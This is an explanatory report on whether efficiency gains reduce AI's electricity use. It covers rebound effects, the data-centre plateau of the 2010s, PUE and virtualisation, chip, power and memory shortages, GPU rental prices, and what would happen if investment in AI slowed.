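The IEA says the main model companies reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the past year. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two-thirds, so new users alone do not explain the growth in spending.

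Customers have also moved to better models. On OpenRouter, the median token in January 2025 came from a model that scored 0.30 on a combined index of test results. By the end of the year, the median score was 0.44. In a 2026 version of their paper, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, Demirer and colleagues compare this with the history of personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their capabilities grew enormously. Buyers of those devices took most of the benefit as better machines. A better AI model does not always use more energy, since a new small model can outperform an old large one. But a customer who always buys the best model available gives up much of the possible saving.

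Other savings go toward generating images and video, which take more computing than text. A high-resolution image can take about ten times as much energy to generate as a short text answer, and a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution.

Agents may matter most, because they can call a model hundreds of times on their own, while a chatbot's use depends on how much its users can type and read. Zhang and colleagues found that the average request from programming agents on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October.

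Zhang and colleagues could not confirm that falling prices caused this growth. An estimate using DeepSeek's pricing suggested that a 1 per cent price cut lengthened requests by about 0.12 per cent, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the effect was positive. Agents may send longer requests mainly because newer models can make good use of them.

### Published claims of a rebound

Many researchers believe that efficiency gains are already increasing AI's energy use. The most detailed evidence is about training. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the training energy of 234 models released between 2013 and 2025. These were the models with enough information for an estimate, out of 897 notable models in an Epoch AI database.

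For 131 of the models, they multiplied the length of the training run by the number of chips. For the other 103, they divided the total number of operations by an assumed 27 per cent of the chip's peak speed. They then estimated energy use from the chips' rated power, with allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this gives 57 million GPU-hours and about 33 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released about two years later, is nearly ten times as high.

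Training energy grew exponentially over the period, even though chips became much more efficient. Models trained on more efficient chips also tended to use more energy in total. Morand and colleagues fairly describe this correlation as "consistent with rebound effect", but newer chips are more efficient and newer models have larger budgets, so efficiency and energy use would rise together even if neither caused the other. Companies also had another reason to spend more, because larger training runs kept producing better models. The study contains no prices, so it can't be used to estimate how much smaller the runs would have been if computing had stayed expensive.

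One of its measures is also hard to interpret. Morand and colleagues use the number of training operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) to judge whether software has become more efficient, and they find no improvement. For a standard language model, this ratio depends mainly on the amount of training text. Training a small model on more text raises the ratio, but it can make the model good enough to replace a larger one, which saves energy every time someone uses it. The study covers only final training runs, so it does not count that saving. It also excludes inference and experimental runs, so AI's total energy use is higher than its figures.

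Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, dispute a forecast by Google researchers that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink as hardware and software improved. They argue that cheaper and more efficient AI also leads to new products, more data centres and more frequent replacement of devices, none of which appear in the energy use of a single model. As evidence of a direct rebound, they cite NVIDIA's shipments of 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient.

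Those shipments show that demand grew by more than efficiency gains could offset, but they don't show that efficiency caused the growth. ChatGPT was little more than a year old at the start of 2024, and companies would have wanted many more GPUs even if the chips had not improved. Luccioni and colleagues call higher consumption "highly plausible", but they acknowledge that similar alarms during the dot-com boom proved wrong, and they ask companies to publish better data.

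Their more modest claim, that efficiency does not guarantee lower energy use, can be shown without an estimate of elasticity. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 even though the energy per task fell, which proves the claim whatever caused the increase. None of this evidence establishes the much stronger claim that efficiency raises energy use above what it would otherwise have been.

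Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge the same difficulty. They worry that cheap methods of adapting open models lead people to make far more versions of them, but say that causal effects "cannot yet be firmly established". Their example suggests a small effect so far. They count 146 adaptations of one family of models and estimate that each took no more than 500 GPU-hours. That is at most 73,000 GPU-hours in total, about 1 per cent of the 7.7 million used to train the original models. They also estimate that adaptations use between half and three times as much computing as the original training, but this would require thousands more adaptations that nobody has counted.

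### Where demand may level off

Some uses of AI already show signs of saturation. Demirer and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025 came from models scoring 0.6 or less on their index, although the best models scored above 0.7. The models customers used for translation had an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.51 for programming. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks as customers move to newer models, while its share of translation work does not decline.

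Translation customers apparently have models that are good enough, so if prices fell, they would have little reason to spend the savings on a larger model, though they could still translate more text. If models become good enough for more uses, software and chip improvements would begin to reduce the energy those uses need.

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens like a commodity, also predicts that overall demand will become less sensitive to price as business use grows. It describes developers experimenting with AI as very price-sensitive and consumer chatbot users as moderately so. It says businesses that have built AI into their software respond less, and systems that need constant answers, such as self-driving cars, hardly respond at all. This is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements. It also considers only customers who already use AI, whereas much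 of the long-run response may come from businesses that start using it because the price has fallen.

Reasoning models and agents are the main reason to doubt that demand will level off soon. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, by Wiesner and colleagues, argues that even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, developers would probably put the gains into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. The paper does not estimate an elasticity, but demand for computing may respond to price more strongly for agents than for chatbots. A company can run an agent all night if the results are worth more than the computing costs, so cost becomes the main limit on how much computing it uses.

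## Has better efficiency ever kept data-centre electricity use flat?

Yes, better efficiency kept it nearly flat for most of the 2010s. In 2018 the world's data centres used only about 6 per cent more electricity than in 2010, although they ran more than six times as many applications. Much of the saving came from cutting waste, such as idle servers and inefficient cooling. AI data centres have less of this waste left to cut, and their computing use is growing much faster.

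### The claim that computers would use half of America's electricity

Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* in May 1999 that handling two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. The text of their article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", appears in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999). In a longer report, Mills estimated that the internet used 8 per cent of American electricity in 1998 and that all digital equipment used 13 per cent. He expected the digital share to reach half within a decade. Newspapers repeated these numbers for years.

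In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999), Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, checked Mills's total of 295 TWh item by item.

| Equipment | Mills's estimate | Berkeley's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh |
| Servers for other web sites | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh |
| Office PCs | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh |
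| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh |
| Home PCs | 31 TWh | 5 TWh |

Mills assumed that a typical mainframe drew 125 kilowatts, about as much as a supercomputer with 520 processors, and then doubled that for cooling. He counted four million web sites as four million servers, although one server can host dozens of sites. He also allowed 1,000 watts for a PC and its accessories, when 200 would have been generous. The Berkeley group had to guess some numbers too, such as five web sites per server, but their corrections cut the total to about an eighth.

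Mills defended his estimate before Congress in February 2000, partly by arguing that Americans had installed over $1 trillion of computer hardware in three years, all of which plugged into a wall. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) replied that buyers were spending more on mainframes than ten years earlier, while the power each one used had fallen by more than half. Hardware spending is a poor guide to electricity use unless one also knows how much power the hardware uses per dollar spent.

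Koomey estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3 per cent of American electricity. Data centres alone used about 1.5 per cent in 2006 and 4.7 per cent in 2024. Adding PCs and phones would not bring the total close to the half that Mills forecast.

Mills was right that data centres would need more electricity, however. Their use nearly doubled in the five years after the hearing.

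### From rapid growth to a plateau

The Berkeley laboratory has since published several estimates of American data centres' electricity use. The growth rates below come from three of its reports, so small differences between periods may reflect changes in method.

| Period | Growth over the period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | nearly 90% | 14% |
| 2005–2010 | 24% | 4% |
| 2010–2014 | 4% | 1% |
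| 2014–2016 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2016–2018 | 27% | 13% |
| 2018–2023 | 132% | 18% |
| 2023–2024 | 14% | 14% |

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, trace the slowdown mainly to slower growth in the number of servers. Shipments grew by 15 per cent a year until 2005, by 5 per cent until 2010 and by 3 per cent after that. The recession cut shipments sharply in 2009, and they did not return to their old growth rate. The power each server needed, which had been rising, also levelled off around 2005.

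### The global estimate

The best-known evidence that data centres' electricity use stayed flat for a decade is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, *Science*, 2020). Governments do not collect statistics on this use, so the paper relies on a "bottom-up" model. Such a model uses sales and typical lifetimes to estimate how many servers of each type are running, then multiplies each number by that type's average power. It adds storage drives and network equipment in the same way, and multiplies the total by PUE to include cooling and other overhead.

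Earlier writers often took an old bottom-up estimate of data-centre electricity use and scaled it up with internet traffic, which rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2018. Masanet and Lei (2020) explain in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that this method captures the growth in demand but misses most of the gains in efficiency. Some of these extrapolations showed electricity use doubling since 2010.

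The bottom-up model gave 194 TWh for 2010 and 205 TWh for 2018. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, lists what happened to the quantities behind the total:

| Quantity | Change, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Servers per application | down fivefold |
| Server energy per unit of computing | down fourfold |
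| Storage energy per terabyte | down almost tenfold |
| Average PUE | down 25% |
| Total electricity use | up 6% |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Servers became faster over those eight years, so each instance could perform more operations. The number of operations therefore probably rose by more than the 550 per cent increase in instances, and the energy per operation fell by more than the energy per instance. News reports such as Axios' *Study* (2020) described the increase in instances as a 550 per cent rise in computing.

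The global total is very uncertain. For 2020, *How much energy do data centers use?* gives a range from 196 TWh, based on the *Science* study, to 400 TWh, based on work by Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute in Germany. The IEA estimates about 270 TWh for that year. The gap doesn't by itself disprove the plateau, since one model may include more equipment than another in every year.

Revisions to the American figures suggest how large the errors can be. In 2016 the Berkeley group estimated that the country's data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014. In 2024 they lowered that estimate to about 58 TWh, partly because the power of the largest servers hadn't kept growing by 7 per cent a year, as they had assumed. That 17 per cent correction is much larger than the 6 per cent rise that Masanet and colleagues found over eight years. Their result is good evidence that electricity use didn't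 double, but it can't show whether use rose or fell slightly.

Sources also disagree about when the plateau ended. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites IEA data in which global electricity use by data centres grew by about 12 per cent a year from 2017, when the *Science* study still estimated that it was nearly flat.

### Virtualisation and idle power

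A server uses a lot of electricity even when it has nothing to do. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, model a conventional server's power as a straight line between idle and full load:

**average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)**

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity that is in use. For example, one server draws at most 365 watts, and 51 per cent of that, or 186 watts, when idle. At 10 per cent utilisation it draws 204 watts, so five such servers, each running one application, draw 1,020 watts. Virtualisation software lets one server run all five applications at 50 per cent utilisation, which draws 276 watts, a saving of 73 per cent. The owner also needs four fewer servers, so computing gets cheaper.

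Manufacturers meanwhile reduced the power that servers draw when idle. In the Berkeley model, it fell from 51 per cent of maximum power in 2014 to 36 per cent in 2023. For the server in this example, that change saves 24 per cent of the electricity at 10 per cent utilisation but only 10 per cent at 50 per cent utilisation. The savings from virtualisation and lower idle power therefore overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

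### The move to large facilities

In 2014, companies' own server rooms accounted for over 60 per cent of the electricity used by American servers. By 2023, their share had fallen to nearly 10 per cent. Almost 80 per cent of the electricity that year went to hyperscale sites, the very large ones run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and to colocation sites, where many customers rent space in one building.

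Large operators pool the work of many customers, so they can keep their servers busier. Shehabi and colleagues assume that average utilisation in 2014 was 11 per cent in small and in-house facilities and 45 per cent in hyperscale ones. By their formula, a hyperscale server used about a third as much energy for the same work, not counting differences in cooling.

### Lower PUE

Large facilities also cool their equipment more efficiently. Many use outside air for much of the year and let their machines run warmer. Small server rooms often keep temperature and humidity within a narrow range, and sometimes one air conditioner adds moisture to the air while another removes it.

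Suppose a company's computers use 100 units of electricity. At a PUE of 1.6, the whole site uses 160 units. If the company moves the computers to a site with a PUE of 1.2, the total falls by a quarter, to 120 units.

The company cannot cut its electricity use by another quarter through lower overhead, because that would require reducing its PUE from 1.2 to 0.9, and PUE cannot fall below 1. Going from 1.2 to 1.1 saves about 8 per cent. Eliminating the remaining overhead from 1.1 would save only 9 per cent.

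This one-off gain was essential to the global plateau. If total electricity use rose by 6 per cent while PUE fell by 25 per cent, the computing equipment must have used about 41 per cent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 (1.06/0.75 = 1.41). Had PUE not changed, data centres' total electricity use would have grown by about 4 per cent a year.

Better chips alone would not have kept electricity use flat in the United States either. Shehabi and colleagues (2016) calculated that American data centres would have needed over 600 TWh more between 2010 and 2020 if computers had kept doing more calculations per kilowatt-hour but utilisation, idle power, PUE and the power of drives and network ports had stayed at their 2010 levels. The report expected actual use to be roughly 700 TWh over the same period. The second half of that period was a forecast, so the saving is partly hypothetical.

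### What ended the plateau

American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. Their use then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to the 2024 report. A newer edition, the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), gives 192 TWh for 2024, 14 per cent more than in 2023. That implies about 168 TWh for 2023. This is slightly less than the earlier estimate, mainly because companies had received fewer GPUs than analysts thought and probably used them less heavily.

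Servers with GPUs or similar accelerators used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. An eight-GPU H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, while a typical conventional server with two processors reaches about 0.6 kilowatts. The accelerator servers mostly took on new work, whereas the cloud servers of the early 2010s often replaced less efficient ones.

AI caused only part of the growth. Conventional servers' electricity use doubled between 2014 and 2023, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60, which accounts for over 40 per cent of the growth in server electricity use. Companies bought around three million servers a year until 2016 and more than 6.5 million in 2022, and the servers also became more powerful. Rottenberg and colleagues attribute the faster growth after 2017 to cloud computing, online video and social media as well as AI.

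The 2016 report did not predict any of this. It projected that server shipments would keep growing by 3 per cent a year and that electricity use would reach only 73 TWh in 2020. In 2020, researchers who had documented the plateau were more careful. Koomey wrote that known efficiency measures could offset one more doubling of demand after 2018 if companies and governments kept pursuing them. Masanet and Lei warned that demand from AI in particular might grow faster than efficiency improved.

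### How much waste is left in AI data centres

Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the industry has already used its biggest source of savings, which was moving from old server rooms to hyperscale facilities. AI companies can't save energy this way because they build in hyperscale facilities from the start.

The PUE figures support this. Smith and colleagues estimate that PUE averaged 1.145 at American facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, against 1.45 for all data centres, and they expect the AI figure to fall only to 1.136 by 2030. Removing all the overhead at the AI sites would save less than 13 per cent of their electricity.

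There may be more to gain from keeping servers busier. Experts told the Berkeley group that servers running AI models for users are much less busy than the 40 per cent it had assumed in 2024, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. The new report assumes 20 per cent utilisation by 2030. It also assumes that an AI server draws 20 per cent of its rated power when idle, and the 2024 report puts the figure at about 70 per cent when working. Under those assumptions, a server uses more than half of its electricity while idle, and doubling its utilisation to 40 per cent would cut the energy for each unit of work by a third.

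No published measurements confirm such low utilisation, and Google's accounting for its Gemini assistant suggests otherwise, since idle reserve machines used only 10 per cent of the energy. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, so even a one-third saving would offset only one year of growth at that rate.

### The forecast that AI training would plateau

The forecast that Luccioni and colleagues dispute came from David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, in 2022. They expected the carbon footprint of training to level off and then shrink if the whole field adopted the best available models, chips, data centres and sources of electricity. The forecast left out inference. It also concerned carbon emissions, which can fall while electricity use rises if the electricity becomes cleaner.

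Evidence since then casts doubt on the forecast but does not strictly disprove it. Individual training runs have used increasing amounts of energy, as the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 show. Rottenberg and colleagues report that Google's emissions rose by 54 per cent between 2019 and 2024, but that figure covers the whole company, and nobody publishes total emissions from training.

Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, criticise Patterson's forecast and older claims about data centres. They mainly object that people treat a fall in one part of the system, such as energy per query or PUE, as evidence that total energy use will stop growing. They ask anyone who predicts a plateau to show what happens to the savings and whether any binding rule limits expansion.

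Google reported in 2025 that it got over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier. Its data centres still used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. A sixfold gain over five years averages about 43 per cent a year. If efficiency improved at that rate in 2024, Google's computing must have grown by about 80 per cent that year.

The criticism is less convincing against Masanet and colleagues, who estimated total electricity use directly. Gujral and colleagues acknowledge that the older studies were often more careful than the public accounts that followed. Gujral and colleagues also call for binding limits as a policy, but data centres' electricity use stayed nearly level in the 2010s without a cap on their growth, so a plateau does not require one.

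### What the flat decade says about cheaper computing

In the 2010s, computing became cheaper and much more common without using much more electricity. Figures from that decade give a rough estimate of how strongly demand responded to price. If the cost of running an application fell fivefold, in line with the number of servers it needed, and this explained all of the 6.5-fold growth in instances, the elasticity of demand was ln 6.5 / ln 5, or about 1.2. Energy per instance fell about 6.2-fold, so total energy use would have stayed level at an elasticity of ln 6.2 / ln 5, or about 1.1.

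Demand would have grown anyway as more people came online, so the true response to price was probably weaker than 1.2. But the cost may have fallen less than fivefold, because servers became more powerful and buildings also cost money. A smaller fall would raise the estimate.

AI differs from the computing of the 2010s mainly in how fast demand is growing. The number of computing instances grew by about 26 per cent a year between 2010 and 2018, and computing per unit of electricity improved almost as fast. The efficiency of leading AI chips now improves by about 40 per cent a year, which would have more than offset the growth in demand in that decade. But electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If their average efficiency improved by 40 per cent that year, the number of operations they performed more than doubled. At that rate of improvement, electricity use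 would level off only if growth in operations slowed to 40 per cent a year.

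## What if the limit is the supply of chips or power, not the price?

In a shortage, the price of hardware no longer determines how much electricity AI uses. An operator short of power uses all it can get, so more efficient chips let it do more computing but don't reduce its electricity use. If chips are scarce, electricity use depends on how many chips the factories ship and how much power each one draws. Both shortages affected AI in 2026, and GPU rental prices rose sharply.

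### A site with 100 megawatts

Suppose a company has a 100-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site can power 50,000 of them. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar ratio, with 100 megawatts powering about 48,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs.

| Chip the company can buy | GPUs at the site | Output | Power |
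|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip | 50,000 | 100% | 100 MW |
| Same chip at half the price | 50,000 | 100% | 100 MW |
| Twice as fast, twice the power | 25,000 | 100% | 100 MW |
| Twice as fast, same power | 50,000 | 200% | 100 MW |
| Same speed, half the power | 100,000 | 200% | 100 MW |

When power is the limit, output rises only if the chip does more operations per joule. Power use stays the same, however strongly demand responds to price. The rebound is exactly 100 per cent, because the operator uses all the energy it could have saved to do more computing.

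Half-price chips could still raise the site's output slightly, because the company could buy more of them and run each one more slowly. The H100 measurements from Erlangen and Epoch AI's breakdown of data-centre power imply that a third more GPUs, each capped at 400 watts, would produce about 11 per cent more text from the same 100 megawatts.

A grid connection limits a site's peak draw but not its yearly total. This site would use about 0.62 TWh a year at the 71 per cent average load in Epoch AI's cost model. S&P Global (2026) puts GPU utilisation at 30 to 40 per cent and thinks better scheduling could raise it towards 70 or 80 per cent. That would increase energy use without new chips or a larger connection.

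The Information reported that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but that the grid could supply only eight, which together have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, until new transmission lines are ready. Chips twice as efficient would let eight buildings do the work of sixteen, but the site would still draw 1.2 gigawatts, and its owners would probably still want the other twelve buildings.

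### When chips are scarce

If factories are at full capacity and every chip finds a buyer with power available, the calculation is different:

**power added in a year = chips shipped × power per chip**

When the supply of chips is the limit, more efficient chips could save electricity. If next year's chip did the same work with half the power, that year's new machines would draw half as much, because buyers couldn't get extra chips to use the power saved. In practice, chip designers have used efficiency gains to make each chip faster, as NVIDIA's rising power ratings show.

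When the price of chips falls, power use can rise or fall, depending on why the price fell. The numbers in this table are invented. Each chip needs 2 kilowatts, and in the last three rows the price falls by the same 30 per cent.

| What happens | Chips shipped in the year | Power added |
|---|---|---|
| Price stays the same | 10 million | 20 GW |
| New factories open | 15 million | 30 GW |
| The seller accepts less profit while factories are full | 10 million | 20 GW |
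| Buyers want fewer chips | 7 million | 14 GW |

If a seller cuts its price during a shortage, its customers save money and the queue gets longer, but the factory produces no more chips. So as long as NVIDIA's suppliers are at their limit, NVIDIA could give up some of its large profits to lower prices without increasing electricity use.

AI chip shipments are still growing quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate from June 2026 of 10.1 million chips shipped in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If power per chip did not change, the chips shipped in 2027 would add 43 per cent more load than those shipped in 2026.

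### The queue for power

It now takes much less time to plan and build a data centre than to supply it with power. According to Spencer and Singh, a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, a gas turbine about five years and a transformer two to three. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, gives four to five years for transformers. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

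Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Virginia, has 70 gigawatts of connection requests, according to S&P Global. The total has tripled since early 2025. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from about 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts.

These queues greatly overstate future demand. Spencer and Singh warn that only a limited and uncertain share of the projects may ever be built. But some operators with chips and customers are clearly waiting for power.

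Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by Fortune (2025), toured China's AI centres and found that people there treated available energy "as a given". Chinese companies are short of advanced chips instead, partly because of American export rules.

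### The memory shortage

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor. The leading GPU systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes of it, and Spencer and Singh expect those of 2027 to have over 1,000. Making a gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so demand from AI has tightened the memory supply for all other computers.

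Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. A new memory factory takes about two years to start production. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that current memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. That still allows very fast growth. Epoch AI put the world's total AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so one year of servers at that limit would nearly double it.

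If 25 gigawatts of servers ran as hard as Epoch AI's model site, they would use about 177 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused centres used in 2025. The IEA projects much slower growth, presumably because many servers draw less than their rated power, are not yet connected or replace older machines.

Expensive memory also held back some construction. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by far more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned projects because the expected returns were too low. Higher hardware prices reduced electricity use here, as the ordinary demand model predicts, although prices had risen because memory was scarce.

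### GPU rental prices

Most customers rent GPUs, and rental prices respond to a shortage faster than list prices. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies about one-year H100 contracts. Tunguz, an investor, follows the Ornn index, which covers completed rentals. IntuitionLabs compares price lists, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices from 75 providers.

| What is rented | Earlier price per GPU-hour | Later price per GPU-hour | Change | Source |
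|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, completed rentals | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) | +114% | Tunguz |
| H100, reserved in advance from Amazon | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% | IntuitionLabs |
| Newest GPUs, median advertised price | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% | Sarı |
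| Oldest GPUs, median advertised price | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% | Sarı |

The changes in rental prices are more reliable than the price levels. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares $2.74, from completed deals in mid-October, with a median of $3.53 in advertisements from the same week. Sarı's medians also depend on which GPU models providers list, so part of the 157 per cent rise may come from a shift towards more powerful GPUs.

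H100 rents rose even though the chip went on sale in 2022 and has had two successors. Some customers renewed at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, although SemiAnalysis says most people had expected the rent to fall sharply as newer GPUs arrived.

AI token prices fell over the same period. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. So token prices are a poor guide to the price of AI hardware, at least over a year or so.

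### Can companies work around the power shortage?

In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people thought. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead calls electricity the most binding limit on American computing. The IEA lists power as one of several bottlenecks that make very fast growth before 2030 less likely.

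The costs support Epoch AI's view. Switching from grid power to on-site gas power at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site by only about 10 per cent, while rental prices for H100 chips rose by almost 40 per cent in five months.

Many companies have decided to pay extra for on-site power. SemiAnalysis counts firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site power equipment for AI, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. But only about 3 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity will be running on such power by the end of the year. The IEA expects data centres to have between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. It also calculates that a site needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable.

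If the 75 gigawatts are generating capacity, they could therefore supply roughly 44 to 58 gigawatts of data centres. That is enough for about two years' production of AI servers at the highest rate the memory supply allows. If companies received all of that capacity by 2030, they would still need the grid for some of their growth, but a shortage of chips might well hold them back as much as a shortage of power.

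The main difficulty with on-site gas power is getting the plants delivered and built. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. SemiAnalysis is optimistic about on-site power, but it heads its own forecast of new power plants "No Gas Until 2028".

Data centres might also get connected sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. S&P Global describes a demonstration in which NVIDIA's software cut the power of 256 GPUs by 25 per cent for three hours without interrupting critical work. Such cuts would help because utilities have to plan for the few hours of highest demand.

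Epoch AI is probably right that the price of power will not stop the growth of AI, but the wait for equipment will probably slow it for several years, as the IEA says. Every successful way around that wait raises AI's electricity use, because it puts chips into service sooner.

### What if investment stopped?

Investors lost some enthusiasm for AI in the autumn of 2026. An index of American-listed chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November, and voters decided nearly all of them against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026).

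A long slump could leave a surplus of cheap hardware. Lovins (2025), an energy analyst who has long argued that forecasts overstate electricity demand, warned of more than $100 billion of unnecessary data centres and power plants. The effect on electricity use would differ between installed chips and unbuilt sites.

An owner keeps an installed chip running as long as its revenue covers the cost of running it, mainly electricity, because the purchase price is already spent. An investor builds a new site only if the expected revenue covers all costs, including the hardware. Assuming 2 kilowatts of equipment per GPU, Epoch AI's model site costs about $1.94 per GPU-hour, including about 14 cents for electricity. If rents fell to $1 per GPU-hour, investors would stop building sites, but owners would keep running GPUs that had customers.

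The real shutdown point is somewhat above 14 cents an hour, because sites also need staff and repairs. But the rent of an H100 could fall by roughly 90 per cent from $2.74 an hour and still be about twice the cost of its electricity.

Low rents would also attract customers with work that was not worth doing at $2.74. Some chips would probably still sit idle, but they would draw about a fifth of their rated power. Electricity use at existing sites would therefore fall less than revenue would.

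Suppose investment stopped with 30 gigawatts running and another 10 nearly finished. Owners would complete most of those sites, since the remaining cost would be small, and the total would rise to about 40 gigawatts. If a sixth of the machines then wore out each year and nobody replaced them, capacity would fall to about 33 gigawatts after one year and 28 after two. Electricity use would fall while hardware was cheap, but the lack of new machines would cause the fall, and low prices would slow it.

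Events in November 2026 fit the first part of this account. Parekh reports that Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 GPUs owned by SpaceX, which rents out computing from its data centres. Together they draw about 94 megawatts, at S&P Global's figure of just under 2 kilowatts each. SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the going rate, instead of planning to retire them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI start-ups that may have rented too many servers and are letting others use them.

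It is too early to call this a glut. The Ornn index for the B200 fell about 9 per cent from its peak in early November, but B200 rents were still 48 per cent higher than in late August. Parekh also reports SemiAnalysis' view that part of the fall comes from extra supply, because new American rules that keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres will send some of those chips to the United States. That would lower rents while American data centres used more power.

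Finance affects new construction much more than existing machines. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, pays 7 per cent interest on most of its debt, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 per cent. For equipment paid off over five years, raising the interest rate from 7 to 15 per cent increases the annual payment by about a fifth, which to a borrower is much the same as a fifth more on the price of the hardware. In August 2026, before the slump, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed an analysis that concluded finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading AI companies. Finance may limit weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave first.

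Local votes can similarly prevent a new site but rarely close an old one. If enough communities refuse, companies will have chips with nowhere to put them, and chip prices and electricity use will both be lower than they would have been. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Some of these projects may move elsewhere, which would leave total electricity use unchanged.

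### Replacing old chips

Cheap new chips could save energy by replacing old ones. In an example from S&P Global, a training system with 2,000 Blackwell GPUs, which uses 4 megawatts, can replace one with 8,000 GPUs from the older Hopper generation (which includes the H100), which uses 15 megawatts. An owner who needed no more computing would save 11 megawatts, or 73 per cent. But an owner who was short of power would use all 15 megawatts to run 7,500 Blackwells, which would do 3.75 times as much work without reducing energy use.

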